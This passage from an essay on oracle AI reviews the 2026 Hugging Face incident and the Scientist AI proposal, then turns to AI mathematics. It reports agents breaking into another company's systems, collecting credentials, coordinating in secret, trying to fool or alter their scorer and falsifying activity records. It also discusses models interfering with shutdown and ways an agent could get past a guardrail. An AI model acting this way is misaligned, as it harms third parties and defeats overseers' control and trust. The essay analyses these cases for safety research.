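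Thorstad replies that the task involved no serious harm, that one experiment can't support a broad conclusion, and that most of the trouble came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind removed the effect in three leading models by telling them precisely how to shut themselves down. The effect also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made an agent trying to preserve itself resist harder. The models seem more likely to have been following their first instruction, to finish the problems, than trying to survive.

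An unfinished task can still produce the behaviour Omohundro predicted, whatever its cause. The models had more problems left to solve and a way to interfere with the shutdown. An oracle that answers one question and stops has neither, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it would behave.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness to break into practice software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used in that way.

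OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

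In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded in August that they instead seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so a stolen answer key would have been little use to them. In the days before the attack, their messages and written reasoning were largely about how to fool or alter the scorer, or hide how they had found the flag, and the attack grew out of this work.

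The agents gained no points from any of this, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't make the check they expected.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on ordinary cheating and calls the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver. But it also says that agents were still working on Hugging Face days after finding the right flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if the agents first looked for solutions and then for a way to make an illegitimate solution count.

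OpenAI connects the behaviour to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed their surroundings for hidden files or scoring code more often over time, and the training reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Acquiring such resources is an instrumental goal much like those Omohundro and Bostrom described, except that it served the group as well as the individual agent.

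METR's conclusion about motive has decent support, since what the agents wrote fits what they stood to gain, but the evidence has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and confined it to one week of events. METR's chief scientist told the newspaper that the AI systems used for the analysis had accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The agents' earlier training was outside METR's scope, so the explanation of where their habits came from is mostly OpenAI's.

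The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, in some cases breaking out of test environments or faking results.

This evidence is more about agents than about oracles. The agents had tools, long tasks and shared software through which they could reach other computers without having to persuade anyone. An oracle that can only send a number to a drug company has no comparable way to reach other computers.

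The agents acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. An oracle with a similar false belief could defeat a carefully designed reward rule, such as the counterfactual oracle's.

The agents also communicated through software that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. Bostrom's plan to compare the answers of several oracles depends on keeping them apart, which failed here with 1,200 agents. Oracles without tools would find it much harder to reach each other, but their builders would still need to check every piece of equipment the oracles share.

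Finally, some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to get information for the others. A system that only maximised its own reward would have had no obvious reason to do that. Even a well-designed reward rule may therefore be a poor guide to what a trained model does in an unfamiliar situation.

### Which forecasts held up

For a few years, Karnofsky's picture of general AI as something that could run as a tool fairly described the most capable systems available. People asked GPT-3 and the early chat assistants questions, and the replies appeared on a screen. His view that connecting a planner to something that carries out its plans was "neither easy nor tempting" has held up poorly. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* made this connection by giving models tools to execute, and companies have found agents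 tempting enough to use in their own research.

He also expected that people would have to understand and formalise intelligence before they could build it. Developers instead built language models by repeatedly adjusting them on a vast amount of text, and were still arguing afterwards about what was inside them. He forecast that people working with computers would surpass human ability before computers did so alone. In persuasion, however, an AI on its own beat expert debaters whom the same AI had coached. This isn't quite a fair test of his forecast, since the debaters used the AI only to prepare, not during the conversations.

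The prediction that training for effectiveness would make systems more like agents looks better supported. OpenAI's account of habits that grew during training fits it. Drexler was right, though, that much of the work could be done as bounded tasks that end once they produce a result. Each ExploitGym run was such a task, but the bounds didn't hold once the agents could leave notes for one another. A single general model can also now do many jobs for which he expected separate services.

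Developers turned chat systems into agents by giving the same kind of model tools and training it to complete tasks. Hundreds of millions of people still use chat every week, and Gwern's forecast that users would systematically prefer agents is harder to judge. Gwern expected agents to win both because customers would pay for results and because acting would make a system more capable. It is less clear what caused the shift, since neither METR nor OpenAI explains why companies moved in this direction. Both causes probably played a part, because training a model to finish coding jobs makes it more capable and easier to sell. Separating them would require training a model of the same size only to predict and answer, then comparing how well it worked and what customers would pay for it.

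## Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in its answers, 2025 to 2026

Language models can acquire preferences about outcomes by imitating people, earning approval and completing tasks. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, an oracle that would be trained to explain its data rather than to do any of these things. They hoped this would make it unlikely to develop goals, whereas much of the earlier work on oracles had dealt with how to contain or reward a machine that might already have them.

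The 2025 design combined a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues thought Scientist AI could help scientists with research, check what AI agents were about to do, and help people build superintelligent AI more safely. The last use is the old "oracle first" plan. They also expected the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

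In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montréal, launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system. It had more than 15 researchers, according to its launch announcement (LawZero, 2025). Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011. The following March, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) described the aim as limiting a system's goals and range of actions while making it more intelligent.

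The 2025 paper used no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which followed in mid-2026, supplied definitions, training requirements and a theorem about the chance that training goes wrong. It stated that the theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

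### One disputed claim

Suppose a hospital doctor writes in a journal that a blood-pressure drug makes patients over 75 more likely to faint, and the drug's maker denies it. A language model trained on both texts would get better at imitating both the doctor and the company.

Scientist AI would first turn each text into a record of who said what, where and when, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. For example, one record might be that a doctor made a claim in a journal on 3 March, and another that a company denied it on 10 March. Both records can be true even though the claims contradict each other. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a similar example: a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence that the company said so, but whether the product is safe is a separate question.

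A second kind of record states a fact directly. The designers use it only for measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because they would record published scientific theories as things people said, but they also give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact.

The disputed claim that the drug makes patients over 75 faint more often becomes a hidden variable, a statement whose truth the system has to infer because the records don't settle it. Whenever somebody asserts a claim, the system must treat the claim's truth as a possible cause of the assertion. This trains it to estimate what is true even in subjects with few direct measurements. People can then ask whether the drug causes fainting, as well as whether a doctor would say so.

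Nobody has a complete method for making these records, though Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve. Software would have to read an enormous number of documents, identify the speakers and distinguish a measurement from a report of one. An existing language model is an obvious candidate, but its mistakes would enter the data.

The designers' remedy is to record most sources as "somebody said", which is fairly safe because the record stays true even if the claim is false. Recording a claim as a fact, such as the company's denial, would be a more serious mistake, because the system would treat it as certain and no later evidence could properly overturn it.

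### How probable is it?

The system is meant to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability before the evidence is considered. Each piece of evidence then raises or lowers that probability, depending on how likely the evidence is if the statement is true compared with how likely it is if the statement is false.

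Suppose the prior probability that the drug causes fainting in older patients is 20%. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If a doctor would publish such a report with a probability of 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the report multiplies the odds by six:

0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%

The company would deny the claim with a probability of 0.80 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false:

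1.5 × (0.80 / 0.95) ≈ 1.26, or 56%

The denial makes little difference because the company would probably have issued it either way. If forty news sites now copy the doctor's article, the estimate stays at 56%, provided they would have copied it whether or not the claim was true. Finally, a trial counts fainting episodes, and its results are five times as likely if the claim is true:

1.26 × 5 ≈ 6.3, or 86%

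In the full system, the prior covers a vast collection of causal models. Each is a program that describes how some things depend on others and on chance, and shorter programs start with more weight. The posterior for a claim X is written

P_n(X) = P_0(X | D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the set of n records. No computer could calculate this exactly for so many programs, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it.

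Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, with no adjustment for the answers' effects. An honest answer can still be wrong. For example, if half of the trial's records were lost, the Predictor might honestly assign a probability of 86% to a false claim.

The design also relies on the idea that facts explain what people say better than habits of speech do, because one fact can account for many statements. A drug that makes people faint would explain the doctor's article, the trial results and a series of worried calls from nursing homes, and a program that explained each separately would be longer. The argument is convincing for fainting but less so for a subject on which hardly any of the speakers have seen the evidence, because a shared rumour might explain their statements equally well. The designers treat this idea as an assumption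 that people should test, for example by comparing the system's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about who would assert it.

### Reasons and release

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might help to answer the question. For the fainting claim, it might propose that the drug weakens the reflex that raises blood pressure when a person stands up. The Predictor then estimates how likely this is, and how likely the claim would be with and without it. With probabilities of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.20, the answer is

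(0.88 × 0.95) + (0.12 × 0.20) = 0.86

The system can average over several such explanations and show them to the user. Training also penalises probabilities that don't fit together, so the Predictor would score worse if it gave those three figures but put the final answer at 30%. This makes it harder for the system to attach a plausible explanation to an unrelated answer. However, explanations can persuade readers in ways that a single probability can't.

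Before anyone sees the 86%, ordinary program code called the scaffold asks the Predictor whether releasing it would make some specified harm more likely. Suppose the designers have specified an outcome in which at least a hundred people suffer strokes after abruptly stopping the drug. The Predictor puts the chance at 1% if the system stays silent and 1.5% if it publishes the answer. The guardrail compares these as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

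ln(0.015 / 0.985) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.41

The system withholds the answer if this increase reaches a threshold, α. It would publish the 86% if α were 0.5 and return "no prediction" if α were 0.2.

Withholding the answer could harm older patients here, because they may go on taking the drug and fainting. Medicine would have many similar cases. Bengio and colleagues say their rule assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and they say other situations need a separate analysis.

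Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose twenty answers each raise the log-odds of the strokes by 0.19, just below a threshold of 0.2. If the increases add up, the chance of the strokes rises from 1% to about 31%, even though the guardrail approved every answer. The designers set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the period of use. They don't prove that the rule for single answers keeps the total below this limit, and they say people must check or assume this for each use.

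### The feedback that training leaves out

In consequence-invariant training, no signal depends on what the system's answers bring about after release. The score that training tries to improve, the method for adjusting the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers.

For the fainting question, the rule forbids the developers to:

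- reward the Predictor when doctors or the company like its answer;
- reward it when patients do well after reading the answer;
- keep whichever trained version made the most accurate forecasts after release;
- penalise a version because they expect its answers to cause strokes.

The last item is on the list because even a reward for preventing harm rewards the AI for influencing the world. Scientist AI leaves harm prevention to the guardrail, whose criteria people can read. The ban on choosing versions by their accuracy after release would also have stopped the company that ran twenty oracles at twenty banks from keeping the ones that caused bank runs.

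The rule allows training on questions about consequences. The Predictor can learn to forecast how patients will react to a published figure of 86%, and training can correct the forecast when it departs from what the existing data support. Developers may also add what happened after release to the data for a later training run. But if they or their customers then chose the version with the best published record, they would reintroduce between runs the selection that the rule forbids within a single run.

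Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form, based on exchanging futures that the past makes equally likely. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. If the system publishes a forecast between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that forecast becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could steer the marker to +10 without losing accuracy, by forecasting a 75% chance of a move right when the marker is below +10 and a 25% chance when it is above.

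Left and right are mirror images in the example, so a Predictor that obeys the mathematical rule and forecasts 75% for "right" at −5 must forecast 25% for "right" at +5. It therefore can't push the marker towards +10 from both places. It could still push the marker towards 0, because that behaviour is symmetrical, and the designers acknowledge this gap. Outside the example, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the designers don't analyse.

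They require only that the training process follow the mathematical rule, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors. They also concede that observing a system's behaviour isn't a good way to check whether its training followed the rule.

### Forecasts that affect outcomes

The 2025 proposal's approach to self-fulfilling forecasts was to ask the system about an imagined world in which it didn't exist or had no effect. This resembles the counterfactual oracle and shares its drawback, that the forecast may no longer be accurate once people have read it.

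By 2026 the designers had changed their approach. The Predictor must answer questions that treat publication as an action, of the form "If the system publishes q, what is the chance that the bank fails?" Deciding to publish a forecast of 99% can't alter the bank's past accounts, even though somebody who sees that forecast might infer that the bank was already in trouble. The Predictor therefore has to learn that choosing which answer to publish changes only later events.

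The scaffold then looks for a value of q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the publication of that value. For the bank whose depositors panic at forecasts of 50% or more, both 5% and 99% qualify. The scaffold chooses between them using a written criterion, such as lower predicted harm, which would lead it to publish 5%. If no value qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest to qualifying. For the event whose chance drops from 80% to 20% once the forecast passes 50%, that value is about 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

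This is better than selecting the bank run by squared error, because people can inspect the criterion and change it. But somebody still has to choose the criterion, and the Predictor has to predict how depositors would react to unpublished forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. The Predictor might learn the general idea of a self-fulfilling forecast from these results without learning much about how frightened depositors behave.

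### The safety bound

Training starts from random numbers, so it could produce a harmful Predictor by accident even if nothing rewards harm. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with permanent silence. To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands of nearly equal loss, where loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior.

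R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000:

1,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 / 1,000,000

At most one training run in a million would then produce a dangerous Predictor. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the theorem would give no information about the risk.

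The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its original share, and no original share exceeds R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. The designers acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once one accepts a limit on C_bad. The case for safety therefore depends on their arguments that both factors are small, and they say that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

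The definition of danger is also limited because it uses the chance of harm according to the posterior, which depends on the available data. A Predictor can therefore count as safe and still contribute to a disaster that the data did not point to.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of them, which is 10,000 wrong judgments. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

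(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the research, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

The chatbot figure is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and without independence the figure could be vastly larger. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single fault, such as treating a certain manipulative style of writing as harmless, that causes all 10,000 mistakes. The dangerous share is then at least one in a million. If C_bad is 1,000, the bound can be no lower than one in a thousand.

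The argument fails at the start for a harm that takes only one mistake. If one Predictor in 100 would wrongly approve a drug that causes fatal falls, and C_bad is again 1,000, the bound is 10, which gives no information. The designers exclude isolated mistakes of this kind. They include escape from human oversight, for example by persuading operators to disable the monitoring, because they expect it to require a long series of coordinated errors. If one persuasive explanation were enough, the argument would fail for that case too.

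An appendix gives a more detailed bound for each band. In simplified notation, it is

dangerous share ≤ e^(K + M + ln N − S)

S measures how rare each harmful pattern of errors is among Predictors with similar loss, and N is the number of such patterns. M measures how far the random starting networks favour these patterns, and K measures how far training favours them by accident. With invented values of 7 for K, 2 for M, 10 for ln N and 40 for S, the bound is e^−21, which is less than one in a billion. If S is only 20, the bound is e^−1, or about 37%, and if S is 19 or below, it gives no information.

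The designers expect S to be huge because the Predictor answers an enormous number of questions and only a few matter to any particular harm. One can picture its errors as an arrow in a space with a million directions, of which 100 matter. An arrow pointing at random has, on average, only one ten-thousandth of its squared length in those 100 directions, far less than it would need to be dangerous.

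A trained network's errors may not be random in this way. According to the appendix, S can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary a lot with little change in its loss. K also stays small only if the information used to guide training, such as the slope of the loss, is a poor indicator of which networks are dangerous. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious source of information about which networks are dangerous, but it can't rule out an accidental one.

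Researchers could test some of this by comparing Predictors with equal loss to see whether the slope of the loss predicts which ones behave dangerously. They could also search a narrow band for dangerous examples. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much, because hardly any would predict well enough to fall in the relevant bands.

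For readers who doubt the limit on C_bad, the paper gives a weaker result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The result describes the expected end point of training, but people would have to use a network whose training stopped short of that point.

### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

A network can acquire a goal that differs from what its training rewards. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal in the Predictor could cause the harms they consider only through coordinated errors, so they already count any such network as dangerous in their theorem. That is right, but it doesn't show that such networks are rare. A hidden goal is the clearest example of a single cause that could produce thousands of coordinated errors, so the chatbot calculation is a poor guide to how often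 these networks would appear.

A related problem is that a network may represent information that never appears in its answers. Getting a system to report this information is called eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by requiring its hidden variables to be sentences and making its training score depend on them. If missing records best explain the fainting data, the proposed reasons should include a statement that records are missing. Information that no sentence could express might still never appear, and the designers say they have not fully solved the problem.

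Bengio maintains that the system may withhold knowledge but that people could trust its high-confidence answers. The 2026 paper supports this with a result about "epistemic caution". For example, it shows that as training continues, the Predictor becomes vanishingly unlikely, on the questions people ask, to be more than 95% sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90%. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Even a failure rate of one in a million would produce 100 overconfident answers a day if people asked 100 million questions a day.

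### Putting the Predictor to work in agents

The first practical use of a Predictor would probably be to check existing AI agents. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a patch for a software weakness. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and other code compares each estimate with a threshold set in advance.

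An agent that wanted to get past this guardrail could search for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent submits 1,000 different harmful plans. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The theorem doesn't cover questions from an adversary. An agent could also give the guardrail false evidence. Lu and Bengio report that in the Hugging Face incident, agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. A Predictor that relied on those records would assess the wrong action. Lu and Bengio therefore want other safeguards around the Predictor, including limits on tools, independent checks, and a one-way copy of the agent's activity that the agent can't alter.

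Bengio also hopes to turn the Predictor into an agent. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the world was demanding agents, and that he could have been clearer about how his work applied to them. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal safely, then take the best one. This is essentially the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky, with a safety condition added.

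Bengio believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to such agents. A separately trained agent might learn to evade the guardrail, but he expects that this wouldn't happen if the same model served as both agent and guardrail. Even without deliberate evasion, a program that takes the highest-rated of a million plans will tend to pick plans whose dangers the Predictor has underestimated. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

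A forum commenter, raymond d, thinks the proposal draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". This is a fair point about the complete system, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that people can build agents around the Predictor. But it still matters how the program learned its ratings, because if it learned only from records of finished games, training never rewarded it for influencing an opponent.

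Another forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, expects a successful Scientist AI to run into the same kinds of failure as agents. It also argues that it is philosophically difficult for an AI to predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this second objection, because its Predictor also has to model the system's own published answers.

### Misuse, money and time

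People could still use an honest Predictor to do harm. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and anyone who controlled the system could remove its guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent such an accident. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

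Readers of the interview disagreed about how much honest answers would help. One hoped that people could ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a plan for building superintelligence would end in disaster, and get a reply such as "88.5%". Another answered that many people wouldn't ask, and that others would go ahead anyway for fear that someone more reckless would build it first. The first reader also doubted that an advice-only system could compete with one that acts, particularly in war. The exchange was informal, but it raises a real problem, since a reliable warning prevents a disaster only if the people who receive it are able and willing to stop.

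Cost is a more immediate obstacle. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support. Training a system to match the leading companies' models would cost billions of dollars.

Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI could use the same kinds of neural network and the same basic training method as current models, and much of the same data. But the 2026 design requires a Predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, so its builders would have to pay for all of its training. Bengio also expects a system that learns causes to reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin asked why AI companies weren't investing in the idea if that was true. Bengio replied that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were concentrating on small improvements that would keep them competitive.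 Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the system would be more capable.

LawZero planned two kinds of experiment. One would train small Scientist AI models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would adapt existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is cheaper but comes without the mathematical guarantees.

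The 2026 paper reports no experiments. On 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page described one, though its list was incomplete and omitted the 2026 paper. The experiment used ordinary language models instead of a trained Predictor. The researchers disturbed the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might detect it and so tell training from ordinary use. That would help a system with a hidden goal to behave well only while training could change it. The result slightly strengthens the worry about hidden goals, but doesn't show whether Scientist AI would avoid them.

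The planned comparison of small models could show whether the new training gives more honest answers without making the system less capable. It would reveal much less about rare dangerous Predictors. Even if researchers could recognise every dangerous Predictor, 1,000 training runs without one would support only the claim that fewer than about 0.3% of runs produce one. Supporting a limit of one in a million would require about three million runs without one.

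## Scientific questions, 2012 to 2026

The designers of Scientist AI expect it to help scientists with research, and supporters of oracles have expected the same of oracles since at least 2012. How much research a machine could do without acting depends on which steps need only information.

A researcher studying the blood-pressure drug that may make patients over 75 faint first proposes a hypothesis, such as the weakened blood-pressure reflex that Scientist AI's Explainer might suggest. She then predicts what various tests would show if the hypothesis were true, and chooses a test. Each of these steps ends in a sentence or a number, so an oracle could do it. Running the test takes patients, nurses and several weeks. An oracle can write the instructions, but somebody else has to carry them out. Finally, the researcher checks the result, which may mean rerunning a calculation or repeating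 the experiment at another hospital.

In some subjects, experiments are themselves computations. An AI researcher can test a training method by having software train a small network and measure the result. A system that does this by itself is using tools, even if it affects nothing outside one computer.

### Choosing between two experiments

An oracle can help people choose an experiment by estimating how much each one would reduce their uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If a hypothesis has probability p, the uncertainty about it is

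H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the fainting has only two possible explanations, a weakened reflex and dehydration, and each has a probability of 50%. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. In the first test, patients stand up while a nurse takes their pulse. Dehydration should make the pulse speed up, while a weakened reflex should leave it nearly flat. Suppose the test points to the correct explanation 90% of the time. Whatever the result, one explanation then has a probability of 90%, and the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits:

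expected information from the pulse test = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The second test looks for signs of dehydration in the blood, but in older patients it is right only 60% of the time:

expected information from the blood test = 1 − H(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits

The pulse test is therefore worth about eighteen times as much. The oracle only has to predict how often each test would give each result, and a few lines of ordinary code can do the rest. Each figure assumes that the hospital runs that test, so the oracle gains nothing by making one test sound more attractive, as with Drexler's routes.

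The hospital can still refuse. The pulse test requires frail people who have already fainted to stand up, and one of them might fall and break a hip. The calculation doesn't include this risk because it measures only information. A doctor might prefer to run the blood test on about thirty patients, which would provide roughly as much information if the errors were independent. Or she might take her patients off the drug and never learn the cause. The calculation also depends on the list of explanations. If the real cause is a heart rhythm disorder that isn't on the list, the results of both tests may strongly favor a wrong explanation.

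### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics comes closest to being a field where research can be done by answering questions alone. A proof is a piece of text, so it suited the 2012 preference for checkable answers. Lean, a programming language for proofs, now lets a computer check research mathematics step by step.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that relies on this check. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one statement and disproved another. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none of the problems.

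Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost of all its attempts passed $220,000. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts but proved problem 548 in only one of three, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem.

Astra worked as an agent with tools. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model could run commands, write files, keep notes and delegate work to subagents. It had no network access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. For the person who set the problem, though, the system worked much like an oracle, since they submitted a question and received a proof if the model found one.

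The checking program ran in a separate container and accepted a submission only if it proved the exact statement in question from permitted axioms. This separation is a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents tried to fool a scorer. An agent could still exploit a bug in the checker, but persuading or frightening a reader would not help it get a proof accepted.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems, many through this release.

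About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts had versions in Lean, which checks proofs mechanically, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

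Press accounts disagree about whether anyone outside OpenAI had vouched for the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more consistent with the withdrawals.

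OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which resembles how people would use an oracle. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can repeat the results. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, was much less like using an oracle. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that this work used a large swarm of agents.

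Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain highly specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, readers have little basis for deciding how far to trust a proof that has no Lean version.

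### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI released in August. In Epoch AI's test, AI translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

A correct formal proof can also differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably sound, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

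Formal verification offers only partial protection, and even that can take a lot of work. By OpenAI's account, its model needed 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. But in Epoch AI's example, an 18-page proof about another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it cited a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Finding forgotten papers is a good use for an oracle, but it is not the same as solving an open problem.

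Some correct proofs may also be of little use to other mathematicians, because an unreadable proof can settle whether a statement is true without giving anyone a method to use on other problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the October manuscripts read like AI junk, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

Outsiders can't do any of these checks if the proof stays private. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

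### An enzyme with an unknown function

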